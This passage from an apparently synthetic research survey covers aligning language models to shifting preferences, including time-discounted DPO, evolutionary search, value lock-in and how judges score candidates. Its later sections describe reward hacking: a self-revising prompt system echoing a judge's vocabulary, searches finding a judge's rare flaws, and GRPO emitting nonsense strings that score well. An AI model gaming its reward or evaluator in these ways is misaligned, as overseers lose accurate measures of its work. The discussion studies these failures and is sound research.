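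*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes of preference change, including new information, social influence and changes in the group of people who give the labels. A change in the group can look just like a change of mind. If a developer replaces American annotators with German ones in June, the labels shift even though nobody has reconsidered anything. Any method that favours recent labels will then favour the German annotators' preferences over the American annotators'.

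### Discounting old labels

Ordinary DPO assumes that each response has one fixed reward. Son and colleagues let the reward depend on the time $t$ as well, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \text{ at time } t)=\sigma\big(r(x,y,t)-r(x,y',t)\big).$$

The goal is a model that fits the rewards at the present time, $T$. Old labels are still useful evidence about those rewards, but less so the older they are. Son and colleagues therefore multiply each pair's loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

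$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma(\beta h_i).$$

Here $t_i$ is the date of pair $i$, $h_i$ is the model's lean towards the preferred response, as in ordinary DPO, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The method, called non-stationary DPO, needs a date on every label but no extra model, and it becomes ordinary DPO as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

With $\gamma=0.9$, labels from the latest period have a weight of 1, those from the period before 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. Over an infinite history the weights add up to $1/(1-0.9)=10$, so the method has an effective window of about ten periods. The latest ten periods hold 65% of the total weight, and older ones hold the rest.

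A short window adapts quickly but relies on fewer labels. The table shows this trade-off for a long history with the same number of labels in each period.

| Discount γ | Effective window | Periods until new labels outweigh old ones | Equally weighted periods that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 199 |

Suppose that 80% of annotators preferred refusals until a sudden reversal, after which 80% prefer balanced answers. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, a model trained three periods after the reversal gives the balanced answer 0.4% of the time. This rises to 32% after six periods and 98% after ten. The discount shifts the weighted labels gradually towards balanced answers, but a small $\beta$ turns that into an abrupt change in behaviour.

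Gradual drift causes a lasting error. The discounted labels are on average ten periods old, so if support for balanced answers rises by one percentage point per period, they understate current support by ten points. When true support reaches 55%, the weighted labels still show 45%, and DPO with $\beta=0.1$ gives the balanced answer about 12% of the time, compared with 88% if the labels were up to date.

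A very short window has the opposite problem. If opinion is stable at 60/40 and the developer collects one label per period, $\gamma=0.5$ gives the latest label as much weight as all the earlier ones together. The model would match the minority's preference 40% of the time, by chance. Collecting more labels in each period reduces this risk without making the model slower to adapt.

Discounting doesn't suit recurring preferences well. With monthly periods and $\gamma=0.9$, labels from the same month last year get only about 28% of the weight of this month's, while less relevant labels from the eleven months in between get more. If the developer knows what drives the pattern, grouping labels by season or by closeness to an election would make more sense.

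### What the theory guarantees

Son and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret, the gap in reward between a model and the best possible model for today's preferences. The proof covers simplified models that score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. The limit rises with the square root of the total drift and falls with the fourth root of the number of labels. For the same total drift, halving the limit takes 16 times as many labels.

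In their setting, though, collecting more labels also means covering more periods. If preferences drift at a steady rate, total drift grows in proportion to the number of periods, so the limit rises as data accumulates. The guarantee is therefore most useful when preferences change for a while and then settle.

The theorem also recommends a discount:

$$1-\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}},$$

where $B_T$ is an upper bound on the total drift and $d$ the number of features. Four times as much drift calls for half as long a window. A developer would have to know the bound in advance, which is unlikely for political opinions.

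### Does discounting work on language models?

The first test used a small artificial problem with 20 labels in each of 100 periods. Preferences changed during the middle third and then stayed fixed. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 80% of new pairs correctly with any discount from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did clearly worse. A sliding window, which discards old labels, ended up about as accurate if it covered 33 periods, roughly the time since preferences had settled, but it needed more training steps.

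Son and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on simulated changes in preferences and measured how often it ranked pairs of responses in line with current preferences. In one set of tests, the labels moved gradually from American survey answers to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO reached more than 60% accuracy, while ordinary DPO and IPO stayed at around 55%. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped ordinary DPO, possibly because the test date never appeared in training and the model had to extrapolate. Dates might work better for recurring preferences, because the model would already have seen a label such as "election month" in training.

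In another set of tests, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain period and another supplied the rest. When the switch came at period 81 of 100, only a fifth of the labels reflected current preferences. A discount of 0.95 gives that fifth about 65% of the total weight, which explains why the method did much better than ordinary DPO when most labels had reversed. In the tests with sudden shifts, the gap reached 20 percentage points. When fewer preferences changed, or none did, the two methods performed about equally well.

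The results are good evidence that discounting works better than ignoring dates, but weaker evidence that it works better than simpler remedies, because the language model tests had no sliding-window baseline. In the tests that switched from helpfulness to safety labels, Son and colleagues also used the date of the switch to set the discount. A developer who knew that date could just delete the older labels. The preference shifts in all these tests were simulated, so they may be cleaner than real ones.

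### How evolution follows a moving target

Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied changing fitness functions for decades. In *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, Jin and Branke (2005) distinguish noisy scores from conditions that change after the search has finished. Human votes can shift for either reason. If an unchanged model's approval falls from 60% to 40%, with 100 votes each time, the fall is almost three times its standard error, so the panel has probably changed. A fall from 60% to 55% could easily be chance.

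A population can adapt quickly to a real change in preferences if it still contains a suitable model. Suppose a genetic algorithm has 100 models, half that refuse and half that balance, and copies each in proportion to its approval. Balancing models have 60% approval and refusing ones 40%, so the ratio of balancing to refusing models grows by half each generation. After eight generations, about four refusing models remain. If opinion then reverses, they need another eight generations to recover to half the population.

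After twelve generations, the expected number of refusing models is below one. Once the last one is gone, only mutation can bring refusals back. A converged population therefore loses most of its advantage over a single model.

*Populations can be essential in tracking dynamic optima* (2016) proves that the advantage exists for a specially constructed class of problems. On these problems, algorithms that keep one solution always run a constant risk of losing the moving optimum. A population almost certainly keeps track of it if changes aren't too frequent, and needs no special rule to maintain diversity. The proof doesn't cover language models, but it shows that the benefit doesn't always depend on the remedies below.

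**Raising the mutation rate** after a change spreads a converged population out again. *Societal Implicit Memory and his Speed on Tracking Extrema over Dynamic Environments* credits this method, called hypermutation, to Cobb. It suits sudden shifts that the developer can detect. But large random changes to a language model's weights also damage its fluency.

**Injecting new candidates** always keeps some variety in the population. *Transfer Learning based Dynamic Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms* (2016) describes Grefenstette's random immigrants genetic algorithm, which replaces some individuals at random. Randomly generated weights would make a language model produce gibberish, so the new candidates would have to be working models, such as adapters trained on other groups' labels. They take places that could have gone to models suited to current preferences.

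**Remembering past solutions** works best when preferences recur. *A Data-Driven Evolutionary Transfer Optimization for Expensive Problems in Dynamic Environments* (2022) notes that memory methods rest on an implicit assumption that old conditions will return. For example, a developer could store the model that people liked before the last election and reuse it for the next one. If opinion shifts to something new, the stored model has no particular advantage over other candidates.

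The same paper describes two further approaches. An algorithm can run several populations side by side, with one searching for new optima while another tracks the current one. It can also predict where the best trade-offs will move. This makes sense when preferences drift steadily, but could point the search in the wrong direction if they reverse.

An archive provides memory automatically, but its scores go out of date. EvoPref places adapters in cells according to their scores, so after a change in preferences many adapters would be in the wrong cells. Retesting a typical archive of 187 adapters on 256 prompts would take about 48,000 responses. If people had to judge them, that could cost more than training a new model.

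Plain evolution strategies (ES) has none of this stored variety, because only the parent survives each update. If today's panel scores the candidates, ES can follow gradual drift without storing old votes, as the urn process does. A reversal is harder to follow. If ES has settled on balanced answers when the panel starts to prefer refusals, it may have to pass through muddled half-refusals that the panel dislikes. A stored model that already refuses would avoid this problem. Long runs of ES updates can also erode unrelated abilities.

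Developers can also use most of these remedies with gradient methods. They can save old DPO adapters, train several in parallel, or restart from the reference model with newly weighted labels. *Adaptive Alignment*, by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, proposes something similar for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the system responds to shifting preferences by switching between trained policies.

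### An early attempt with evolving agents

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms*, applied selection to the problem of changing norms. Their system, EvolutionaryAgent, evolves a population of simulated people and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Each simulated person has a written personality, career and worldview, and a language model decides how they behave.

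The simulation runs from 2000 to 2050, with new social norms every ten years. Every two simulated years, an observer reviews each agent's behaviour and questionnaire answers, then gives the agent a fitness score and written feedback. The best-adapted agents survive and reproduce, and their offspring replace the worst-adapted. Each offspring inherits a mixture of its parents' traits. A language model may rewrite some of these traits as a mutation.

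Li and colleagues chose the initial norms and the direction in which norms should evolve. Their framework can derive later norms from the behaviour of the fittest agents, but the main comparison used norms fixed in advance so that it could be reproduced. The public did not vote on the norms. GPT-4 wrote the questionnaires, and in most tests GPT-3.5 Turbo, rather than a person, was the observer that judged whether agents followed the norms.

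The baselines were a plain language model and two methods for agents that learn from feedback, ReAct and Reflexion. Their scores tended to fall when the norms changed, partly because the agents' memories still reflected the old norms. EvolutionaryAgent stayed relatively stable with six different language models. Larger populations tended to do better, and higher mutation rates raised average fitness but made it more variable. The agents' scores on ordinary tasks also improved, although Li and colleagues tested only 50 examples from each of three datasets.

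These findings fit the theory that a varied population adapts better to change. But the test may have been easy. In one example from the paper, the norm changes from prioritising environmental sustainability to sharing the benefits of technology fairly. A generally public-spirited agent could satisfy both, whereas a switch from refusing to balancing requires a different answer to the same question. The observer also rewarded what agents wrote about the norms, so the gains may partly reflect personas that were good at writing text that GPT-3.5 scored highly. The study had no DPO baseline.

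### Following values across nine centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested gradient methods over a much longer period. (This is not the Qiu team that scaled up ES.) The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, and used each version as a stand-in for people of its time. In each century, the AI model being tested receives new preference labels from that century's stand-in.

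The PG-Follow challenge measures how closely the AI matches the current stand-in on 19 dimensions of morality and worldview. It adds up one similarity score per century, so the total can't exceed 9. PG-Predict gives more credit for matching the values of later centuries. The table compares RLHF with DPO under different training schedules. "Extrapolated" means the researchers trained on labels projected forwards from the trend in past labels, using the more elaborate of two projections.

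| Labels | Starting point each century | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Previous model | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Current | Original model | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Extrapolated | Previous model | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Extrapolated | Original model | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

DPO did best with the simplest approach, which was to keep training the previous model on the latest labels. Extrapolation didn't improve DPO even on the prediction task. RLHF was less stable, and some runs damaged the model's ability to follow instructions.

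Qiu, Zhang and colleagues call these results exploratory and report that the stand-ins could reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. More than 99% of the documents were in English. The experiment shows that repeated DPO can follow a sequence of changing models, but it does not show that the method would follow a changing public equally well.

None of these studies compares evolution directly with time-weighted DPO. Son and colleagues compared gradient methods with each other, Li and colleagues compared evolving personas with other agents, and ProgressGym tested only RLHF and DPO. A fair test would give an evolving population and non-stationary DPO the same dated votes and compute, then measure how quickly each recovers from a reversal in preferences. It should also include a set of saved DPO models.

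### When the model changes what people want

The examples so far have assumed that opinions change independently of the language model. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) instead present a mathematical model in which each user has a personal assistant that learns the user's values, and using the assistant influences those values.

Three quantities change over time. $V$ is the user's values, $M$ is the assistant's estimate of them, and $E$ is the set of values that would work best in current social conditions. The assistant updates its estimate at a rate $\lambda$, while the user learns from society at a rate $w$ and is drawn towards the assistant's estimate with strength $\alpha$:

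$$\frac{dM}{dt}=\lambda(V-M),\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V).$$

Suppose that $E$ moves at a steady speed $v$. Eventually $V$ and $M$ move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. Setting $dM/dt=v$ in the first equation gives $v=\lambda(V-M)$, so

$$V-M=\frac{v}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the assistant lags ten time steps behind its user's preferences. Non-stationary DPO with $\gamma=0.9$ has the same lag, because moving an estimate 10% of the way toward new evidence each period is equivalent to discounting old evidence by 10% each period.

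The second equation shows what this lag does to the user. Substituting $M-V=-v/\lambda$ and $dV/dt=v$ gives

$$E-V=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Without an assistant, $\alpha$ is zero and the user is $v/w$ behind. With the default settings in Tomašev and colleagues' simulations, $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$ and $w=0.05$, so the assistant doubles the user's lag from 20 steps to 40. It unintentionally holds people to their old values by reflecting an outdated picture of them. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in.

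After a sudden change in conditions, simulated users took much longer to recover if their assistant strongly influenced them, and in an extreme case they did not recover. They kept using the assistant because its estimate still matched their own outdated values, so they had no reason to distrust it. Recovery was slowest when the assistant had a strong influence but learned slowly.

Lock-in could also slow down society as a whole. In one extension, social conditions move towards people's average values at a rate $\kappa$, in addition to changing for outside reasons at speed $v_{\text{exo}}$. The overall pace of change is then

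$$v=\frac{v_{\text{exo}}}{1+\frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

If $\kappa=w$, society moves at half the outside speed without assistants, and at a third of the outside speed with assistants when $\alpha=\lambda$. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, since nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\kappa$ for real assistants.

A higher $\lambda$ reduces the lag, although Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could cause oscillations. Their equations also leave out the danger that an assistant can push people towards new values. Because $M$ is an average of the user's past values, the modelled assistant can only pull people back towards those. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on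 average for at least two months.

A model that adapts quickly may follow opinions that it helped to create. Suppose an assistant's balanced answers persuade some users that balance is what they want. Their next labels favour balance, and the developer trains the model further to give balanced answers. Giving older labels less weight strengthens this loop, because the people who gave the latest labels have had the most exposure to the latest model. Evolutionary selection based on fresh votes has the same problem.

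PG-Coevolve, ProgressGym's simplified version of this loop, also trains the human stand-in on the AI's outputs. A higher score means the stand-in's values end up closer to those of later centuries. DPO on current labels scored 36.7 and RLHF 38.6, while DPO on extrapolated labels scored 39.0. Extrapolation may therefore help more when the AI influences people than when it only has to match them, but with so few runs the difference could be chance.

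Tomašev and colleagues also consider an assistant that weakens its influence when the user falls behind social conditions. In their simulations, this frees the user to adapt, and it works better if the assistant also learns faster. A real assistant would need to measure how far its user's values are from those that suit current conditions, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it could only use indirect signals.

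Their model also assumes that social conditions always change in a direction worth following. They accept that this can be wrong, for example when a society erodes human rights, and that an attachment to older values could then protect people. Suppose that a large majority supported a minority's rights for a hundred periods, until a campaign turned an equally large majority against them. A language model trained with ordinary DPO on all the labels could keep favouring the old majority's view for about another hundred periods. With a discount of 0.9, it could switch to the new majority's view after seven.

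## Who judges the candidates, and can the search exploit the judge?

A model can follow current opinion only if someone keeps supplying new judgements. DPO learns from labels that people give once, but an evolutionary method needs a new score for every candidate. People can rarely supply that many, so the scores usually come from another model. This scoring model makes mistakes, and a search through thousands of candidates may find ones that it scores too highly.

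### How many judgements does each method need?

The table compares some of the training runs from earlier sections. The ESSA and GRPO runs all use adapters of rank 8.

| Training run | Judge | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on HH-RLHF | People | about 170,000 pairs, labelled once |
| EvoPref on HH-RLHF prompts | Reward model and safety classifier | about 410,000 responses |
| ESSA on HelpSteer2 | Reward model | 144,000 responses |
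| Adapter GRPO on HelpSteer2 | Reward model | 163,840 responses |
| ESSA on IFEval | Rules | 1,764,000 responses |
| Adapter GRPO on IFEval | Rules | 122,880 responses |

EvoPref's total number of scores comes from 32 adapters answering 256 prompts in each of 50 generations. The version in Guo's thesis runs for 200 generations, so with the same number of prompts it would need about 1.6 million scores.

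Evolution sometimes needs fewer judgements than reinforcement learning. In Korotyshova and colleagues' experiment on HelpSteer2, ESSA (evolution) used 12% fewer than GRPO (reinforcement learning), although GRPO raised the reward more, from 1.82 to 3.13, compared with 2.91 for ESSA. But on IFEval, ESSA used 14 times as many judgements as GRPO.

If each judgement took a person one minute, an EvoPref run would take about 6,800 hours of judging, only about 2.4 times the 2,800 hours needed for the DPO labels. But a developer can reuse the DPO labels to try ten values of $\beta$, whereas ten EvoPref runs would need 4.1 million scores. Each EvoPref generation also produces 8,192 responses, which would take 137 hours to judge, and the next generation can't start until they are scored. One judgement per response would hide disagreement between people, and asking five people about each would multiply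 the work by five.

### What happens to disagreement inside the judge?

Guo et al. and Korotyshova et al. both scored responses to HH-RLHF prompts with the same open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which gives each response a single number. If 60% of the people whose preferences trained such a model preferred a balanced answer and 40% preferred a refusal, a well-fitted model scores the balanced answer about 0.41 higher. Every balanced candidate then gets the same advantage. The score doesn't show that 40% of people disagreed, so an evolutionary method can't recover the minority's preference from it.

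**One judge per group** keeps disagreement between groups visible. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treated each country in a set of international opinion surveys as a group. A small model for each country predicted how its people would divide between the answers to a question, then scored how close Gemma 2B, the language model in training, came to that prediction with its own. A central server combined the scores and used them to train Gemma with PPO, but the combined score could also serve as fitness in an evolutionary search.

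The rule for combining scores matters a great deal. Take the four models on the Pareto front in the earlier example, with scores from a panel that wants refusals and a panel that wants balance:

| Model | Refusal panel | Balance panel | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Refuses, but lists reading | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| One line for each side | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
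| Both sides at length | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The reading list ranks highest by the average, the one-line summaries rank highest by the minimum, and the two extremes tie by the maximum. Srewa and colleagues warn that averaging can hide a group's needs. They propose an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. If two groups have past scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the second gets 88% of the weight.

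They report that this rule gave the fairest results while keeping alignment scores competitive. But their fairness index is lenient. It equals $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. A model that scores 0.8 with one group and 0.4 with another gets an index of 0.9, which is high enough for the adaptive rule to switch back to plain averaging. The index also gives a perfect score of 1 to a model that serves every group equally badly.

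Separate judges also need data about who gave which label. *BA-DPO* (2026), which models individual annotators to correct for their biases, recommends treating annotator identifiers and bias estimates as personal data.

**Sparse human votes** are another option. A reward model could score most candidates while people check the current parent every ten generations. If they judged 200 responses each time, a run of 50 generations would need 1,000 human judgements. These checks could reveal that the reward model's scores no longer matched the public's judgements, but would be too few to guide each update.

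Approve-or-reject votes also often tie when each candidate gets only a few, and a tie gives the search no direction. Two candidates that each have 50% approval tie half the time after one vote each, 18% of the time after ten and 6% after a hundred. Cho and Han derived a formula for the chance of such ties when answers are either right or wrong, and its predictions were off by 0.02 on average across 12 configurations. They also note that training succeeds with a population of one when the reward is graded, in their case by how probable the model makes the correct text. Asking people for a score from 1 to 5 should therefore waste fewer votes on ties. Using the DPO loss on stored pairs as fitness would also give a graded score and need no new votes, but it would not judge fresh responses.

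**Surrogate scoring** uses a model to predict the result of an evaluation that would take more compute or labour. For example, a surrogate could score all 32 EvoPref candidates and send only the best eight to a panel, which would cut the panel's work by three quarters. Guo and colleagues suggest surrogates for models of 70 billion parameters or more, and human feedback during the search, but leave both to future work. A surrogate trained on pooled votes would have the same weakness as a pooled reward model, and it could discard a minority's preferred candidate before anyone saw it.

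### Memory, communication and speed

With 48 GPU-hours each, EvoPref needed at most 24 gigabytes of memory and DPO, which has to calculate gradients, needed 40. Korotyshova and colleagues reduced memory use further by storing a model's weights at four bits per number. This let ESSA evaluate a candidate with 72 billion parameters on a single processor, whereas their GRPO setup split the model across four. The lower precision reduced a 32-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 by about one percentage point.

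ESSA's workers also exchange only a seed and a reward for each candidate, which is eight bytes per candidate and about a kilobyte per update for 128 candidates. Gradients for all the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model would take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Adapter GRPO exchanges far less than that, and Korotyshova and colleagues found that the exchange took up only about 8% of its time.

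They also measured how many minutes Qwen2.5 32B took to reach 83.5% on MATH500:

| Processors | ESSA | Adapter GRPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 206 | 394 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 111 | 210 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 31 | 178 | 5.8 |
| 128 | 20 | 153 | 7.8 |

ESSA became ten times faster with only eight times as many processors, which parallel computing alone can't explain. The 16-processor run scored 622,592 responses over 19 updates. At the measured speed of 236 seconds per update, the 128-processor run must have reached the target after about five updates. Extra processors shouldn't reduce the number of updates needed, so part of the gain is probably due to chance variation in when a run reaches the target.

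At the largest scale, an ESSA update was about 1.5 times faster than a GRPO update, even though ESSA generated eight times as many responses. GRPO underused its processors and spent about half of each update on steps other than generating responses, such as calculating gradients.

This advantage depends on having a fast judge. Checking the maths answers took less than a second of each ESSA update. A judge that took 18 seconds longer for every 4,096 responses would make an ESSA update as slow as a GRPO update, because ESSA has eight times as many responses to score. Korotyshova and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model that needs a lot of compute could reduce or remove the benefit, and a human panel certainly would.

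### The luckiest candidate looks best

Even an unbiased panel can mislead a search. Suppose 30 candidates are equally good, and each gets 100 votes from people who are evenly split. A candidate's approval then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}=5\text{ percentage points}.$$

The highest of 30 independent normal values is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The apparent winner will therefore have a measured approval of about 60%, ten points above its true approval.

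The best candidate can easily lose. If one of 30 candidates has a true approval rate of 55% and the rest have 50%, the better one comes first only about 18% of the time.

Adding votes reduces the effect of luck slowly. With 400 votes per candidate, luck still gives the winner a five-point lead. Reducing that lead to one point would take about 10,400 votes per candidate, or 312,000 in all.

**Re-evaluation** takes far fewer votes. 100 new votes on the winner will average 50%, whatever happened in the first round. The developer should base the estimate on the new votes alone, because pooling both rounds would give 55% and keep half the error. To choose between several promising candidates, a panel could cast 100 votes on each of the 30 candidates and then 400 new votes on each of the top five, 5,000 in total.

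Averaging keeps evolution strategies (ES) from relying on one lucky candidate, because every candidate contributes to the update. But if all 30 candidates are equally good, ES still takes a full-sized step in a random direction, because it uses z-scores. Smaller steps over more updates let the errors partly cancel out, but require more votes.

An archive can keep a lucky score indefinitely. EvoPref tests every adapter in a generation on the same prompts, which makes comparisons within that generation fairer, but it draws new prompts for each generation. An adapter tested on easy prompts could therefore keep its cell over better adapters later tested on harder ones. Chance can also put an adapter in the wrong cell if its true score is near a boundary. For example, an adapter whose responses are safe 89% of the time would score 90% or more on about 30% of random sets of 256 prompts. Retesting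 archived adapters on new prompts would correct both errors.

The same caution applies to published results. In their competition maths experiment, Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they used the benchmarks they reported to choose which saved versions of the ES model to present. They say this is standard practice, but it probably inflates the chosen versions' scores slightly.

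### When more search makes the result worse

New votes can correct a score that was high by chance, but they can't correct a flaw in the judge. If a reward model favours long answers, scoring the candidates again only makes the long ones more certain to win. This can lead to reward hacking, where a candidate scores well on the reward but fails at what the reward was meant to measure.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system that revised its own prompts. One mutation raised a judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Evolutionary search can evidently exploit a judge without changing any weights.

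Wahi also calculated what happens when a judge picks the best of $n$ responses. The example has five possible responses, and the judge gives its top score to a poor one that the model produces only 0.5% of the time. As $n$ grows, the true quality of the chosen response rises from 0.31 to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 because a large enough sample almost always contains the poor response. With 30 samples, the chance of including it is 14%. An evolutionary search varies models instead of sampling from one, but a larger search also has more chances to find a rare flaw.

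Whether a search exploits its judge also depends on how it generates candidates. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tested GEPA, which improves prompts by asking a language model to propose changes. The proposing models seemed to avoid suggesting hacks, probably because of their alignment training. Explicitly asking them for hacks led to significantly higher rewards in at least one environment. So the proposing models had initially filtered out hacks that selection would have accepted, which random noise in a model's weights would not do.

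*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and related methods also degrade when they move far from the reference model, in much the same way as RLHF, even though they have no separate reward model. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers, a model trained on their labels with DPO can learn to write longer answers.

### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues provide the main evidence that ES is less prone to reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to give shorter answers with both ES and GRPO. For each prompt they had a shortest correct answer $s$, and the reward for a response $y$ was

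$$R=-\left|\,\text{length}(y)-\text{length}(s)\,\right|,$$

with length in characters. They rescaled this so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a difference of 2,000 characters.

Training used only two prompts, a request for 3 + 5 and a question about whether penguins can fly, supposing that all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The listed answer to the second was "No". The test had eight short questions, such as what the capital of France is and how many days are in a week, with 20 sampled responses to each.

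Both methods generated 30 responses per prompt in each of 1,000 updates, and the researchers repeated every setting four times. They tried three noise scales for ES, with no KL penalty, and eleven KL penalty strengths from 0 to 1 for GRPO. The table shows the settings they reported, all with an average reward above 0.85. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense outputs |
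|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, but ES never did. The reward depended only on length, so these strings scored the same as real answers of the same length. When the correct answer is "8", for example, any single character gets the full reward.

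ES also achieved a similar or higher reward while changing the model's behaviour less, and its results varied much less between runs. The averages for the first two GRPO settings leave out the runs that produced nonsense, so they make GRPO look better than it was. Leaving them out may also help explain why KL divergence doesn't fall as the penalty rises.

ES moves a model's parameters much further than GRPO does, but the KL divergence under ES is low because most of that movement hardly affects what the model writes.

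### Why might ES resist hacking?

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. GRPO samples words at random, so every position in a response could produce a meaningless symbol. If that symbol earns a high reward, training makes it more likely. ES instead draws noise once for each candidate model, which then generates its most probable response.

The other explanation, which Hayes and colleagues also describe, is that ES maximises the average reward of many slightly altered models. An exploit that works only with very precise parameter values will fail in most of those models. Suppose an honest solution earns 0.9 over a wide range of one parameter. A hack earns 1.0 within $0.1\sigma$ of one value, where $\sigma$ is the noise scale, and 0 everywhere else. About 8% of the candidates around the hack would land in that range, so their average reward would be about 0.08, compared with about 0.9 around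 the honest solution.

This protects against fragile exploits but not robust ones. If a reward model gives higher scores to long, confident answers, nearly all the slightly altered copies of a long-winded model will still be long-winded. The protection also weakens as $\sigma$ shrinks, because ES then averages over a smaller region.

ES earned the conciseness reward without cheating, but this wasn't a strong test of whether it resists exploiting a judge, because nonsense could never score higher than a correct short answer. A better test would use a judge that scores an exploit above a correct answer, as reward models sometimes do.

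The experiment was also small, with one model, one simple reward, two training prompts and at most 12 ES runs. If ES had a 22% chance of producing nonsense in each run, all 12 runs would be clean about 5% of the time. Qiu and colleagues reported reward and KL divergence but not how many test answers were correct. They suggest that ES may also make it easier to preserve a model's ethical guardrails, but this experiment didn't test that.

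### What if the judge is biased?

Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, uses evolution as a mathematical model of ordinary RLHF. Two models compete for a judge's approval, and each can behave in an aligned or a misaligned way. The judge divides one point between them. In each cell, Model 1's share comes first:

| | Model 2 aligned | Model 2 misaligned |
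|---|---|---|
| Model 1 aligned | $a,\;b$ | $1-\epsilon,\;\epsilon$ |
| Model 1 misaligned | $\epsilon,\;1-\epsilon$ | $c,\;d$ |

The judge prefers aligned behaviour but makes mistakes at rate $\epsilon$. When both models behave the same way, their shares depend on whether the judge favours one of them. The frequency of each behaviour then follows the replicator equation, as in the urn of votes, so behaviours that earn more than the average become more common.

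If $\epsilon=0.1$ and the judge is neutral, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are all 0.5. Against an aligned rival, Model 1 scores 0.5 if it is aligned and 0.1 if it is misaligned. Against a misaligned rival, those scores rise to 0.9 and 0.5. The same is true of Model 2, so both become aligned.

Now suppose the judge strongly favours Model 2, perhaps because of its tone, and gives Model 1 only 0.05 when both behave well. If Model 1 misbehaves, the judge's mistakes can give it 0.1, so training selects misaligned behaviour.

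Mattsson concludes that such a judge leads to a stable outcome with one aligned and one misaligned model. This is correct if the judge favours Model 2 only when both behave well. But Mattsson's condition also requires the same bias when both misbehave ($c<\epsilon$), which makes the outcome unstable. With $c=0.05$, Model 2 can raise its share from 0.90 to 0.95 by joining Model 1 in misbehaving. Model 1 then does better by behaving well, and the cycle continues. Misalignment therefore persists, with Model 1 misaligned about 94% of the time and Model 2 about 6% over the long run.

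The bias also has to be extreme. If Model 1 got 0.3 when both behaved well, it would still get more by behaving well than the 0.1 it could get by misbehaving. The analysis assumes unlimited rounds and very large populations, and includes no experiments with language models. It does show that selection can reward misconduct even when nobody wants it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) similarly argues that learning from human rewards produces alignment only as far as the environment rewards appropriate conduct.

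Measurements suggest that selecting responses by score doesn't always increase misalignment. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) proves that selection should change misalignment only if high-scoring and low-scoring responses differ in how often they are misaligned. For example, if 30% of the top half and 10% of the bottom half are misaligned, keeping only the top half raises misalignment from 20% to 30%. In most of the cases tested, misalignment varied by less than ten percentage points across scores, and training without selection had similar or better effects. One exception was a model with a tendency to hack rewards. A developer could check a few hundred responses for a link between score and misalignment before starting a search.

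When people contest a principle, they also disagree about what counts as bias. A judge who favours balanced answers looks biased to someone who sees neutrality as refusal. *BA-DPO* points out that preference data alone can't determine which features of a response reflect bias and which reflect quality, so the developer has to declare which are which and should involve the people affected.

### How can developers check the judge?

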